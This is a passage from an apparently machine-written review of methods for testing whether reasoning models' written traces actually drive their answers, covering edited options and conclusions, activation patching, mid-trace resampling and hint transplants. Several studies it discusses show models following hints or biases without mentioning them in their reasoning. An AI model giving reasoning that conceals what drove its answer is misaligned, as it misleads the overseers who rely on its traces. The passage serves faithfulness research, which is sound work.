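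Measuring the chance rate is safer. An auditor can count how often the target answer appears in unedited rollouts, or after an edit of the same length that shouldn't affect the answer, such as rewording a correct step. She can also put the content of the tested edit where it should make no difference. These controls are essential on true-or-false questions, because any changed answer is the target.

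### Relabelled and corrupted options

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models using edits with known consequences. Four were R1-Distill models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the others were QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B. The questions were the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and 88 from the "global facts" part of MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the traces for the main results, so the six models were continuing another model's reasoning. Their average scores were similar when they continued their own traces.

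Two kinds of edit restate the answer options partway through the trace. The first relabels the options by moving each one up a letter, so the text of option B is now labelled A. A model that was going to answer B should answer A if it accepts the new list. The second corrupts the correct option by keeping its letter but changing its text slightly to make it wrong. This edit implies that the model should choose a different option, but not which one.

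After the edit, the model wrote the rest of its trace. Another language model then extracted the conclusion and judged whether the continuation had openly corrected the edit. A case counted as faithful in either of two situations:

- The model openly corrected the edit and kept its original conclusion.
- The model didn't correct the edit, and its conclusion changed as the edit implied.

Of the four responses to a planted mistake described in the last section, openly correcting the mistake and following it both pass, while silently correcting it and never using the step both fail. A model that openly corrected every edit would score 100% without ever switching to the answer the edit implies, so the score is not a flip-to-target rate.

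The researchers wrote each edit in two styles. Both give the altered list, but a continuing step opens with "Let me check the options again" and a backtracking step opens with "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in". The table shows the share of cases scored as faithful, averaged over the six models and three positions in the trace.

| Edit | GPQA, continuing (%) | GPQA, backtracking (%) | MMLU, continuing (%) | MMLU, backtracking (%) |
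|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled options | 38 | 57 | 40 | 72 |
| Corrupted option | 54 | 63 | 68 | 68 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking steps score higher because they prompt the model to re-evaluate its reasoning. I think the wording is a more likely explanation. The continuing step misreads, without explanation, a list that is still in the question. The backtracking step is worded as if it had outside authority, and for relabelled options it also says that the model will continue "using this corrected set of options". The version for corrupted options has no such statement, and its advantage disappears on MMLU. The models may be following an instruction, as they may have done with the planted order to leave out Einstein.

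Corrupting the options also has a much higher chance rate. A model that ignored the trace and picked a letter at random would match the letter implied by relabelling a quarter of the time and move away from a corrupted option three quarters of the time. This could account for much of the difference between the rows. A run with a correctly restated list would have measured the chance rate for both edits, but the researchers don't report one.

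Two of their examples, both from QwQ-32B, show how the scoring rule treats awkward cases. In the first, the inserted list put 19% beside the letter C. QwQ chose "B) 19%", using the same label as before the edit, and never mentioned the discrepancy. This counts as unfaithful, although reading the options from the question was sensible.

In the second example, the trace was heading for C when an inserted correction changed option B from $1,000 to $1,500. QwQ rejected the correction because the user had supplied the options, but then chose B, even though the new figure was no reason to abandon C. Anyone counting all changed answers would have recorded this as the model acting on the inserted information.

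### Changing the conclusion of the trace

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers edited the end of the trace by appending a conclusion in favour of a wrong option. The direct form asserts that the wrong option is the most appropriate answer. The plausible form is a short argument for that option, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in the style of the preceding step. Each edit names one option, so an answer that matches it counts as a flip to target.

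They then closed the think block and collected answers both by free answering, which let the model write an explanation first, and by immediate answering, which forced it to reply at once. In the table of GPQA results, the first four columns show how often the answer agreed with the planted conclusion, and the last shows how often a model gave the same answer both ways.

| Model | Direct, free (%) | Direct, immediate (%) | Plausible, free (%) | Plausible, immediate (%) | Same answer both ways (%) |
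|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23 | 77 | 20 | 39 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41 | 72 | 27 | 34 | 68 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24 | 47 | 54 | 60 | 71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 63 | 67 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 15 | 24 | 28 | 54 | 67 |
| QwQ-32B | 17 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 84 |

The last column measures how much the answer stage matters. About three in ten answers depended on whether the model could write an explanation first for four of the six models, and half did for the smallest model. So models often do more reasoning in the answer stage, at least on hard questions with a contradictory trace. They usually do less of it on MMLU. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote an average of 14 tokens in the answer stage on MMLU, compared with 214 on GPQA, and its MMLU answer was the same with or without an explanation in 93% of cases.

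On GPQA, immediate answering increased agreement with the planted conclusion in 11 of 12 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern with one exception, but in their MMLU results, immediate answering lowered agreement in half of the comparisons.

The paper calls the last column "draft reliance" and takes identical answers as a sign that the trace alone determines the answer. Identical answers don't establish this, as QwQ's results show. QwQ had the highest share of identical answers on GPQA but the lowest agreement with the planted conclusion, so most of its identical answers differed from the conclusion it had just read. It could have taken them from the unedited part of the trace or answered from the question both times.

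The same ambiguity affects every case in this test where the model keeps its original answer, because the model may still be relying heavily on its trace. The edited trace contains a long argument for one option and names another at the very end, so it implies the new answer only if the last sentence overrides everything before it. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could answer freely, it was more than twice as likely to follow an argued conclusion as a bare assertion, which is a reasonable way to treat contradictory text. The researchers note that departing from the final conclusion can improve accuracy when the earlier reasoning was sound.

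The flips are easier to interpret. When forced to answer at once, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the answer stated in a bare assertion in 77% of cases on GPQA and 98% on MMLU, far more often than chance. This is good evidence that the last sentence influenced the answer, but the model may only be copying, since the cue for a letter comes right after a sentence that contains one. The result is little evidence about whether the derivation above that sentence matters.

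The table allows an unusually clean comparison between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. After this training, average agreement with planted conclusions fell from 41% to 30% on GPQA and from 82% to 50% on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues infer that such training makes models less sensitive to the content of the trace. It could also have made the model better at spotting a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning.

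### Tests on newer models

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, reused the conclusion edits on Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model at successive stages of reinforcement learning. They compared the results with a hint test, in which another model judged the traces. For Qwen3-4B, stages that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, while for the smaller model the relationship varied by subject. However, at stages with high hint scores, the answer tended to attend less to the trace and more to the prompt. Xiong and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gains to stronger reliance on the trace.

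*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) covers the widest range of recent models, with 12 open models that include Qwen3-8B and 32B, gpt-oss-20b and 120b, and Magistral-Small. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a specific wrong answer, and the researchers placed it at the start of the think block. They excluded every case where the model had already reached the argument's conclusion without seeing it, because agreement would not show that the argument had any effect.

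To count as faithful, a model had to keep the same position from trace to answer, both with and without the planted argument, or openly explain why it changed. The planted argument also had to change the position taken in the model's own reasoning or in its answer. Any change counted, even though each argument supported one particular answer. This matters little on the true-or-false tasks, but on multiple-choice and mathematics problems the benchmark can't distinguish a model that followed the argument from one that was confused by it.

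Qwen3-32B scored 73% and gpt-oss-120b scored 28%. The low scores come mainly from inconsistency and less often from a lack of influence. The gpt-oss models often dropped the planted argument and reasoned towards a different conclusion without saying what was wrong with it. This is a fault if we want the trace to read as one coherent explanation, but it is also a way of recovering from the planted argument, so a low score doesn't mean the model is easily misled.

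Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered scores, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. This is consistent with the Skywork comparison, although more frequent silent corrections would lower the score in both experiments.

### When the question offers another route

A model can ignore an edit if it can still get the answer from the question. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters with tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. They tested 12 models and switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, so these edits were not made in think blocks.

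In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a rubric of true-or-false items, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true items. In another, it predicts the output of a short Python function by listing the variables' values step by step. Flipping a rubric item or changing a variable's value implies exactly one new grade or output. In the other two tasks, the model checks facts and the answer is a verdict that can flip, so it is harder to tell a change to the implied answer from any other change.

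The table shows results for the Qwen3 models. "Own" is how often the answer matched what the model's own structure implies, and "edited" is how often it matched what the edited structure implies.

| Model | Grading, own (%) | Grading, edited (%) | Code, own (%) | Code, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92 | 74 | 48 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63 | 71 | 55 | 35 |
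| Qwen3-14B | 82 | 77 | 54 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 86 | 66 | 27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83 | 83 | 74 | 17 |

The largest model followed its edited rubric 83% of the time but its edited code trace only 17% of the time. A grade is hard to produce without adding up the rubric, whereas a capable model can work out a function's output from the source code, which is still in the prompt. How much a model appears to depend on its written steps can therefore vary with the task. The "own" columns alone would not show this, because an answer that agrees with an unedited structure may have come from either the structure or the prompt.

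Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the structure to an external tool that calculates the answer. With the tool, the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it fell to under 3 percentage points in most cases. They conclude that the gap was "largely computational", meaning that models had trouble applying the rule. This doesn't fit well with their explanation of the code results, which is that capable models bypassed the trace. Bypassing is the better explanation there, since the larger models are better at the calculation but follow the edit less. The tool also makes the task much easier, because a model only has to copy the edited structure into a tool call.

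They also report that models follow an edit that introduces an error more readily than one that repairs an error. But they made repairs only where the model's own structure was wrong, and introduced errors only where it was right. The two sets of problems probably differ in difficulty, which could produce the asymmetry even if models don't favor either kind of edit.

### Text edits and activation patching

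Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) argue in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that text edits make models look more dependent on their written steps than they are. They tested this by giving Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B questions that require two to six successive lookups among facts about invented words, so that the models couldn't rely on answers remembered from training. A made-up example is to state that "The guardian of Blick is Grunkum" and "The rival of Grunkum is Tavo", then ask for the rival of Blick's guardian. The models were told to write each intermediate result on a numbered line, but the paper doesn't state whether these lines were inside a think block.

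Every step has a known target. If the prompt also says that the rival of Morb is Sesh, then changing "Step 1: Grunkum" to "Step 1: Morb" implies the answer Sesh. In the text test, the researchers made this change, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

Their alternative was activation patching, which copies a model's internal states from one run into another at a chosen layer and position. If the answer changes to match the run that supplied the states, this is causal evidence that the states carry information the model uses. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the same reasoning when a patch restores a correct answer. Here the states came from a run in which the model had written Morb because the prompt contained a different fact, while the visible word in the patched run stayed Grunkum. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

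| Intervention | Flips to target (%) |
|---|---|
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2 |
| Patch the states at the step, layer 8 | 76.9 |
| Patch the same states at a random position | 11.3 |
| Patch the states at the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch after the answer | 0 |

The random-position control gives a good estimate of the chance rate because it patches in the same content and changes only the position. The difference between 76.9% and 11.3% is strong evidence that the model reads the step at the position where it is written. In another control, the researchers patched in a name from a different problem, absent from the current facts. The model answered with that name in 1 to 15% of cases, so it does not simply repeat whatever name is patched in.

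When the two tests are compared item by item, 111 answers flipped only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The difference of 11.4 percentage points is too large to be chance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say it arises because the text test overstates how much the answer depends on the step.

Their control suggests another explanation, that patching may not fully replace the fact. In the control, the researchers patched an invented fact in the prompt and had the model write all its reasoning again. The model can get that fact only from the prompt, so a complete replacement should have produced the new answer every time, except for occasional mistakes in later lookups. The patch did so only 83% of the time. Patching the step produces the new answer about 93% as often as that (the paper gives 96%), and the control's 17-point shortfall from 100% is larger than the gap between the two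 tests.

We would expect patching to be weaker than a text edit for two reasons. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in place in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas a text edit changes the word in every layer. The patch also loses part of a name when the old and new names have different numbers of tokens. As expected, patching at layer 4 worked slightly better, at 78.3%.

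Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also object that after a text edit the model may just be rereading its altered transcript. But rereading is how a written step affects later text in any run, edited or not, so a test of whether the answer depends on the text of the trace should measure it. The question also stays in the context in both tests, so a model that works directly from the facts given there could ignore the patch as well as the edit.

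Weak patching accounts less easily for why the gap was 20.2 points on two-lookup problems but only 6.6 on six-lookup ones. On short problems, the model may have worked out much of the answer from the prompt before writing the step. An explicit wrong word might then override that earlier work where a partial patch can't. If so, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are partly right, because the text edit would give the step a role it didn't have in the original run. Reporting the 83% ceiling separately for each chain length would help settle this. If patching the fact in the prompt also fails more often on short chains, the patching technique is at fault.

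For Qwen3-1.7B, the overall flip-to-target rates were 67.6% for text edits and 54.8% for patching. The patching rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But the model produced a usable correct run on only 120 of the 250 problems. On long chains it may often read the new name and then make a mistake in the remaining lookups, which would lower the flip-to-target rate even if the model wasn't bypassing its steps. Counting unchanged answers and new wrong answers separately at each chain length would distinguish bypassing from lookup mistakes.

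Other experiments have also found it easier to steer a model by editing its text than by editing its internal states. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a text grid with a key and a locked door. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act, its action tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing internal states gave only limited control, even where a probe could reliably read the relevant information.

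The way an edit is built also affects whether it works. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a module to edit the internal states of two recent models so that they would respond as if the prompt had been different. Training the module to match the model's output probabilities worked better than training it to reproduce the internal states. A patch may therefore fail because the edit was poor, even when the model does use the information at that position.

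Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating text-edit scores as upper bounds. By the same reasoning, their patching scores are closer to lower bounds, which would mean that Qwen3-4B uses between 77 and 88% of its written steps on these lookup problems.

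## Resampling from the middle of a trace

In resampling, the model writes the alternative text itself, whereas the edits in the last two sections inserted text written by someone else. The auditor cuts the trace just before a chosen sentence and samples many continuations through to a final answer. She also samples continuations with the sentence left in place, and compares the two sets of answers.

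Resampling from the middle of a trace is close to a randomized experiment. The text so far fixes the model's distribution over next sentences, so which one it writes on a given run is random, like whether a patient in a drug trial gets the drug or a placebo. If the answers that follow one sentence differ from those that follow another by more than sampling error, the choice of sentence caused the difference.

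### Two measures of importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this comparison into a score for each sentence. Call the original sentence $S_i$ and the sentence the model writes in its place $T_i$. Let $A_{S_i}$ be the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'_{S_i}$ the final answer when the model resamples from that point. The resampling importance of the sentence is

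$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i})\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

The trouble with this score is that the model often writes much the same sentence again. Those rollouts tell us nothing about what happens without it, and they pull the score towards zero. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the replacements with a different meaning:

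$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector. They counted a replacement as different, and kept it, if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8. This was the median similarity between originals and replacements in their data, so about half of the replacements pass.

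Take step 1 of the pens trace, "18 pens make 6 groups", and suppose a weaker model sometimes reads £2 as the price of a single pen and answers 36. These counts are invented:

| Rollouts | Number | Answer 12 | Answer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Replacement with the same meaning | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Replacement with a different meaning | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All replacements | 100 | 68 | 32 |

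The answers split 80/20 with the step and 50/50 without it, so the counterfactual importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.22\text{ nats}$$

The resampling importance compares 68/32 with 80/20 and is only 0.04 nats, because 60 of the 100 replacements restated the step. Neither score shows which answer became more likely. With only two answers, the difference of 30 percentage points is easier to read, and its sign shows the direction of the change.

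### How many rollouts are enough

With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 5 points for a share of 50% and 4 points for a share of 80%. In the example, only 40 rollouts passed the filter, which raises the standard error on the 50% to about 8 points. The 30-point drop is still more than three standard errors, so the step almost certainly matters. The size of its effect is far less certain, because the estimate of 0.22 nats has a standard error of about 0.13 nats.

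Estimated divergences are also too high on average. Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, and a divergence can't be negative, so a sentence with no effect still gets a positive score. With $k$ possible answers, $m$ rollouts without the sentence and $n$ with it, that score averages about

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This noise is a negligible 0.01 nats for two answers and 100 rollouts on each side. It rises to roughly 0.22 nats for five answers and only 10 replacements that pass the filter, which is as large as the real effect in the example. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements differ. An auditor can measure the noise by shuffling the rollouts between the two groups many times and recomputing the divergence each time.

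Answers with a zero count cause a different problem. If 5 of 100 rollouts without the sentence end in 24 and none of the rollouts with it do, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The usual fix is to add a small count to every answer, but the result then depends on the size of that count. With three possible answers, the term for 24 is about 0.10 nats if 1 is added to each count and about 0.31 nats if 0.01 is added.

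One batch of rollouts per sentence is enough, because the rollouts that keep sentence 5 are the same ones that resample sentence 6. This halves the number of rollouts, but one unlucky batch makes two neighbouring sentences look important. Traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences, and in a trace of that length about 7 sentences would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of about 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts, and the 20 traces in the paper need nearly 290,000. Forcing an early answer 100 times at each sentence takes the same number of samples, but each is only a few tokens long, while a resampled continuation can be thousands of tokens long.

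### Planning and calculation

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chose ten that it solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations were the most common (33%), followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking (14%).

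Their forced-answer score is the divergence between the answers the model gives when stopped just before a sentence and just after it. Calculations rank highest on this score, but plans and expressions of uncertainty rank above both calculations and recalled facts on counterfactual importance. The paper calls sentences with outsized influence on the rest of the trace "thought anchors".

Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. A calculation gives a result that a model can use immediately if it is forced to answer. Resampling gives the same step a low score because, once the model has decided what to calculate, it will usually get the same result however it words the step. A plan contains no result, so it helps little with a forced answer, but resampling it can produce a different plan, which can lead to a different calculation.

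The upward bias doesn't easily explain why plans rank above calculations. Fewer replacements pass the filter for calculations, so noise should inflate their scores more. The filter is a bigger worry, because sentence embeddings tend to capture topic better than exact numbers, so "6 × 2 = 12" and "6 × 2 = 14" may count as the same sentence. The filter would then discard replacements in which the result changed, making calculations look less important than they are. Comparing the numbers in the two sentences as well as their embeddings would show how much this matters.

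### The base-16 case

The paper's main example is the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but multiplying 5 by 4 gives 20, which is one too many because the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, not 0110.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reaches an answer of 20 bits early in its trace. In sentence 12 it writes that it should check this. In sentence 13 it writes "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal" and proposes then working out how many bits that number requires. It converts the number to 419,430, notes that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and reaches an answer of 19 bits in sentence 41.

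The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answers don't show this jump. A model stopped at sentence 13 has only a calculation that gives the wrong answer, 20, and a suggestion of another approach, so its forced answers are never correct.

Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13:

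| Replacement | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Look at the first digit, 6, which is 0110 in binary | Wrong |
| Convert the number to decimal first | Right |
| Convert the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Think about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Convert the number step by step | Right |

Five rollouts are too few to prove much, but they illustrate the method. A resample that converts to decimal first only rewords the original plan, so the filter should remove it. Two of the three failures work directly with the binary digits, where it is easy to count the leading zero by mistake, while converting to decimal avoids that zero.

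The case also shows that an answer can appear in a trace long before rollouts reliably end in it. The model reaches 19 in sentence 41, then identifies a contradiction with its earlier 20, repeats the whole conversion, and repeatedly reconsiders the leading zeros. Rollouts all ended in 19 only when they started after sentence 73.

### How far the result carries

The ranking depends on the problems. A sentence can only shift the distribution of answers if the alternatives lead to different answers. On the original pens question, finding the price of one pen and counting groups of three both give 12, so choosing between them has almost no counterfactual importance, even though it determines what the model writes next. Most sentences also score low on problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A low score in these cases doesn't mean that the model answered without using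 its trace.

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves about half the time. This left room for effects to appear, and probably favoured problems where the choice of approach decides the outcome. A model can also get long multiplication right about half the time, but there the method is fixed and one wrong digit spoils the answer. Calculations would probably rank much higher on such problems. The researchers also left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agree, which removes much of the late checking.

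Ten problems are a small sample for a general claim about reasoning, even if their traces contain many sentences. The pattern also held in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the researchers used the same ten problems, and both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

*Thought Anchors* also scores sentences by how much attention they receive from later sentences, using the attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Plans and expressions of uncertainty score highly again, but so do self-checks, which have low counterfactual importance. Across sentences, the attention score correlates at only 0.22 with the resampled effect on later text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the attention score on another R1-Distill model and finds that many influential sentences are plans or self-reflection. Because the two scores are weakly correlated, this finding adds little support to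 the resampling result.

Wei and colleagues fairly object that resampling takes a lot of compute and is not very local, since it replaces the sentence and everything after it. An importance score therefore covers the total effect of a sentence, including the effect of every later sentence it brings about. Bogdan and colleagues define a measure for attributing one part of a trace to another, although Wei and colleagues write that the method can't do this. The measure is the probability that a later sentence appears, in some wording, when $S_i$ stays, minus the probability that it appears when the model has replaced $S_i$ with something different.

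They used this measure on a trace about a book with 488 pages, where the question is how many more 4s than 8s the page numbers contain. The model got 89. Its next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", made the model 32 percentage points more likely to write that it would go through each step again. So the doubt led to checking, but the checking didn't help. The correct difference is 90, and the model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49.

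### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also test whether a hint that the trace never mentions changed the answer through the trace or directly. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the route through the trace on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B is wrong:

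1. Ask each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. Keep 40 questions where the hint makes its answer at least 10 percentage points more likely.
2. For each question, pick by hand one trace that ends in the hinted answer and never mentions the hint.
3. Cut the trace after each sentence in turn, and place the part before the cut in an open think block under the same question without the hint.
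4. Sample 100 continuations from each cut and count how many end in the hinted answer.

The hinted answer became more likely as the transplanted part grew longer, and the rise was usually gradual, without one decisive sentence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, the researchers' earlier blog post on the experiment, illustrates the effect with a 30-sentence trace whose first 8 sentences raise the rate of the hinted answer from 10% to 30%.

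The new prompt contains no hint, so the hint can influence the answer only through the transplanted text. In the notation used for the pens table, $q$ is the hinted prompt and $t$ is its trace, while $q^*$ is the prompt without the hint and $t^*$ is the trace the model writes under it. The test compares $A(q^*,t)$ with $A(q^*,t^*)$. The difference is an indirect effect, measured from the unhinted prompt. This measurement is unusually clean because the model itself wrote the transplanted text for the same question.

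This test doesn't measure the hint's direct effect on the answer. In the original run, the hint was still in the context when the model answered, so the model might have chosen B whatever its trace contained. The opposite transplant, which puts a trace written without the hint under the hinted prompt, would test this. If the model still answers B, the hint can produce that answer without acting through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava estimated both the direct and indirect effects of a professor hint, and found a significant effect through the trace even when the trace didn't mention the hint.

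### Nudged or written to order

Macar and colleagues describe the hinted traces as "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases each of the many small choices made in writing a trace, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their blog post's example, a sentence favouring the hinted answer might go from a 5% to a 10% chance of appearing. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, which suggests that the hint also makes the model less likely to reconsider. They also report in the post that the sentences that most raised the probability of the hinted answer tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely.

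The rival account is the common-cause pattern described earlier, in which the model settles on B when it reads the hint and writes the trace to fit. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this account, but they prefer to see the trace as genuine reasoning with a bias, partly because hints usually fail to change the answer. The transplant results fit both accounts, because a convincing argument written to justify B will also persuade a model that never saw the hint, and more of the argument will persuade it more. Forcing answers partway through the trace under the hinted prompt would be a better test. If the model already answers B after one sentence, it probably chose B before working out the argument.

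Another difficulty is that Macar and colleagues used only traces that ended in B. In any such trace, the chance of ending in B has to rise from the starting rate to nearly 100% by the end, when the text more or less states the answer. This would happen even without a hint. If traces written without a hint were not selected by their answer, they would give a flat curve on average, because the chance of ending in B is the same before a sentence as after it, averaged over all the sentences the model might write next.

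The missing control, transplanting traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, would have been easy to run. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal rerun on a personal website, reports that on 28 of these problems the model gave the hinted answer about 30% of the time with no hint and no transplanted text, and 99% of the time with the whole trace transplanted. There must therefore have been many unhinted traces with the same wrong answer, and their curves would have shown how much of the rise is due to the hint. Another option is to transplant randomly chosen hinted traces, whatever their answer, so that any average rise would come from the hint.

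The rerun used the same hinted traces in two smaller models, along with traces that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that ended in the correct answer. The table shows how often each smaller model gave the answer the trace was heading for.

| Model and transplanted trace | No text (%) | Whole trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hinted | 29.6 | 92.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, correct | 33.4 | 90.7 |
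| Qwen3-1.7B, hinted | 29.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct | 36.4 | 84.1 |

Transplanted correct traces influenced the models' answers about as strongly as hinted ones, so the effect isn't specific to hinted traces. Qwen3-1.7B sometimes didn't follow the trace, but mainly when the trace contradicted the answer it was already likely to give. On the 7 problems where it followed the correct trace but not the hinted one, it gave the hinted answer only 1% of the time without any transplanted text.

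The rerun also showed that the 47 entries in the original problem set contain only 38 different questions, so the 40 curves in *Thought Branches* may come from somewhat fewer than 40 independent cases. The rerun itself left 6% of Qwen3's replies ungraded because it used the original rule for extracting answers, which missed some of the formats that model uses.

### Hints that argue and hints that assert

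In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (September 2026) repeated the transplant on medical questions with the same 14-billion-parameter model. They compared two kinds of misleading sentence in the prompt: a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and aFlat assertion that the option was correct. They took 20 traces of each kind in which the model chose the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 continuations per cut, 28,870 in all.

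After a made-up claim, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% rate about a third of the way through the trace (median 0.35). After a bare assertion, it didn't reach that rate until 0.72 of the way through. The researchers conclude that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an asserted answer has its effect closer to the end.

They also ran the test in reverse, taking traces in which the model had resisted the misleading sentence and placing them under the prompt that contained it. The wrong answer became less likely, falling to 50% at 0.29 for claims and 0.55 for assertions. The order is the same, though this difference is only just significant.

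Linzmayer and Elhadad see the results as consistent with nudged reasoning, but the results for the bare assertion fit that account poorly. The bare assertion is the closest match to the professor hint, and a steady nudge should have produced a steady rise, not a late one. A late rise would also result if the model reasoned fairly neutrally and then, with the assertion still in view, chose the asserted option near the end. The transplant would miss most of that influence because it removes the assertion. The researchers note that they had no matching traces without a misleading sentence, so the late rise could just reflect when this model usually commits to an answer. That could explain the difference between the two kinds of sentence only if the questions also differ, which is possible with 20 traces of each.

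With 30 continuations per cut, a share near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. A cut where the true rate is 40% will reach 50% or more about one time in six, so the first cut to reach 50% is often too early. This error affects both kinds of sentence and is unlikely to reverse their order. Traces that don't mention the misleading sentence are also unusual, which is a more serious limit. When this model took the wrong option in the part of the benchmark that the researchers examined, its trace mentioned the sentence in 1,571 cases and left it out in 208.

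### Spreading the rollouts over many traces

Resampling one trace many times takes a lot of compute, and the results apply only to that trace. To study bias in hiring, Macar and colleagues instead resampled many traces, but only once from each sentence. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job and varied only the name, which suggested a Black or White woman or man. They used eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. For each résumé and name, they collected and resampled 500 traces, then pooled sentences with similar meanings.

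A sentence's effect here is the change in the share of "yes" decisions after the model writes it. The strongest effect came from a reminder that the question is only whether the candidate should be interviewed, which raised the share by 7.5 percentage points on one résumé. On another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanies a "no" decision 99% of the time but has almost no effect, because earlier text has already determined the decision.

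Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men also tended to raise the share of "yes" decisions, with a modest correlation of 0.25. This is some evidence that the name affects the decision by changing what the model writes about an identical résumé. The researchers estimate that the sentences account for 77.5% of the name's effect, but they got that figure from a regression on which sentences appeared, not from resampling. The regression also counts sentences that only state the decision, so the true share that passes through the reasoning could be much lower.

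## Deleting steps from a trace

When an auditor resamples a sentence, the model writes something in its place. She can instead delete the sentence and put nothing there. Researchers use "removing a step" for several operations that give the model quite different strings:

| Operation | String the model receives | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete step 2 and keep the rest | P + open + steps 1, 3 and 4 + close + cue | The answer |
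| Delete step 2 and regenerate everything after it | P + open + step 1 | A new ending to the trace, the closing marker, a reply |
| Keep only a chosen subset | P + open + steps 2 and 3 + close + cue | The answer |

Regenerating is the same as resampling from that point. Keeping the rest of the trace usually leaves the answer unchanged, because later steps repeat or presuppose what the auditor deleted. The pens trace shows how:

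| Deleted step | What the remaining text still contains |
|---|---|
| 1. 18 pens make 6 groups | The 6 in step 3 and "6 groups" in step 4 |
| 2. Each group costs £2 | The 2 in step 3, and the price in the question |
| 3. 6 × 2 = 12 | The 12 in step 4 |
| 4. Check: 12 / 2 = 6 groups | The 12 in step 3 |

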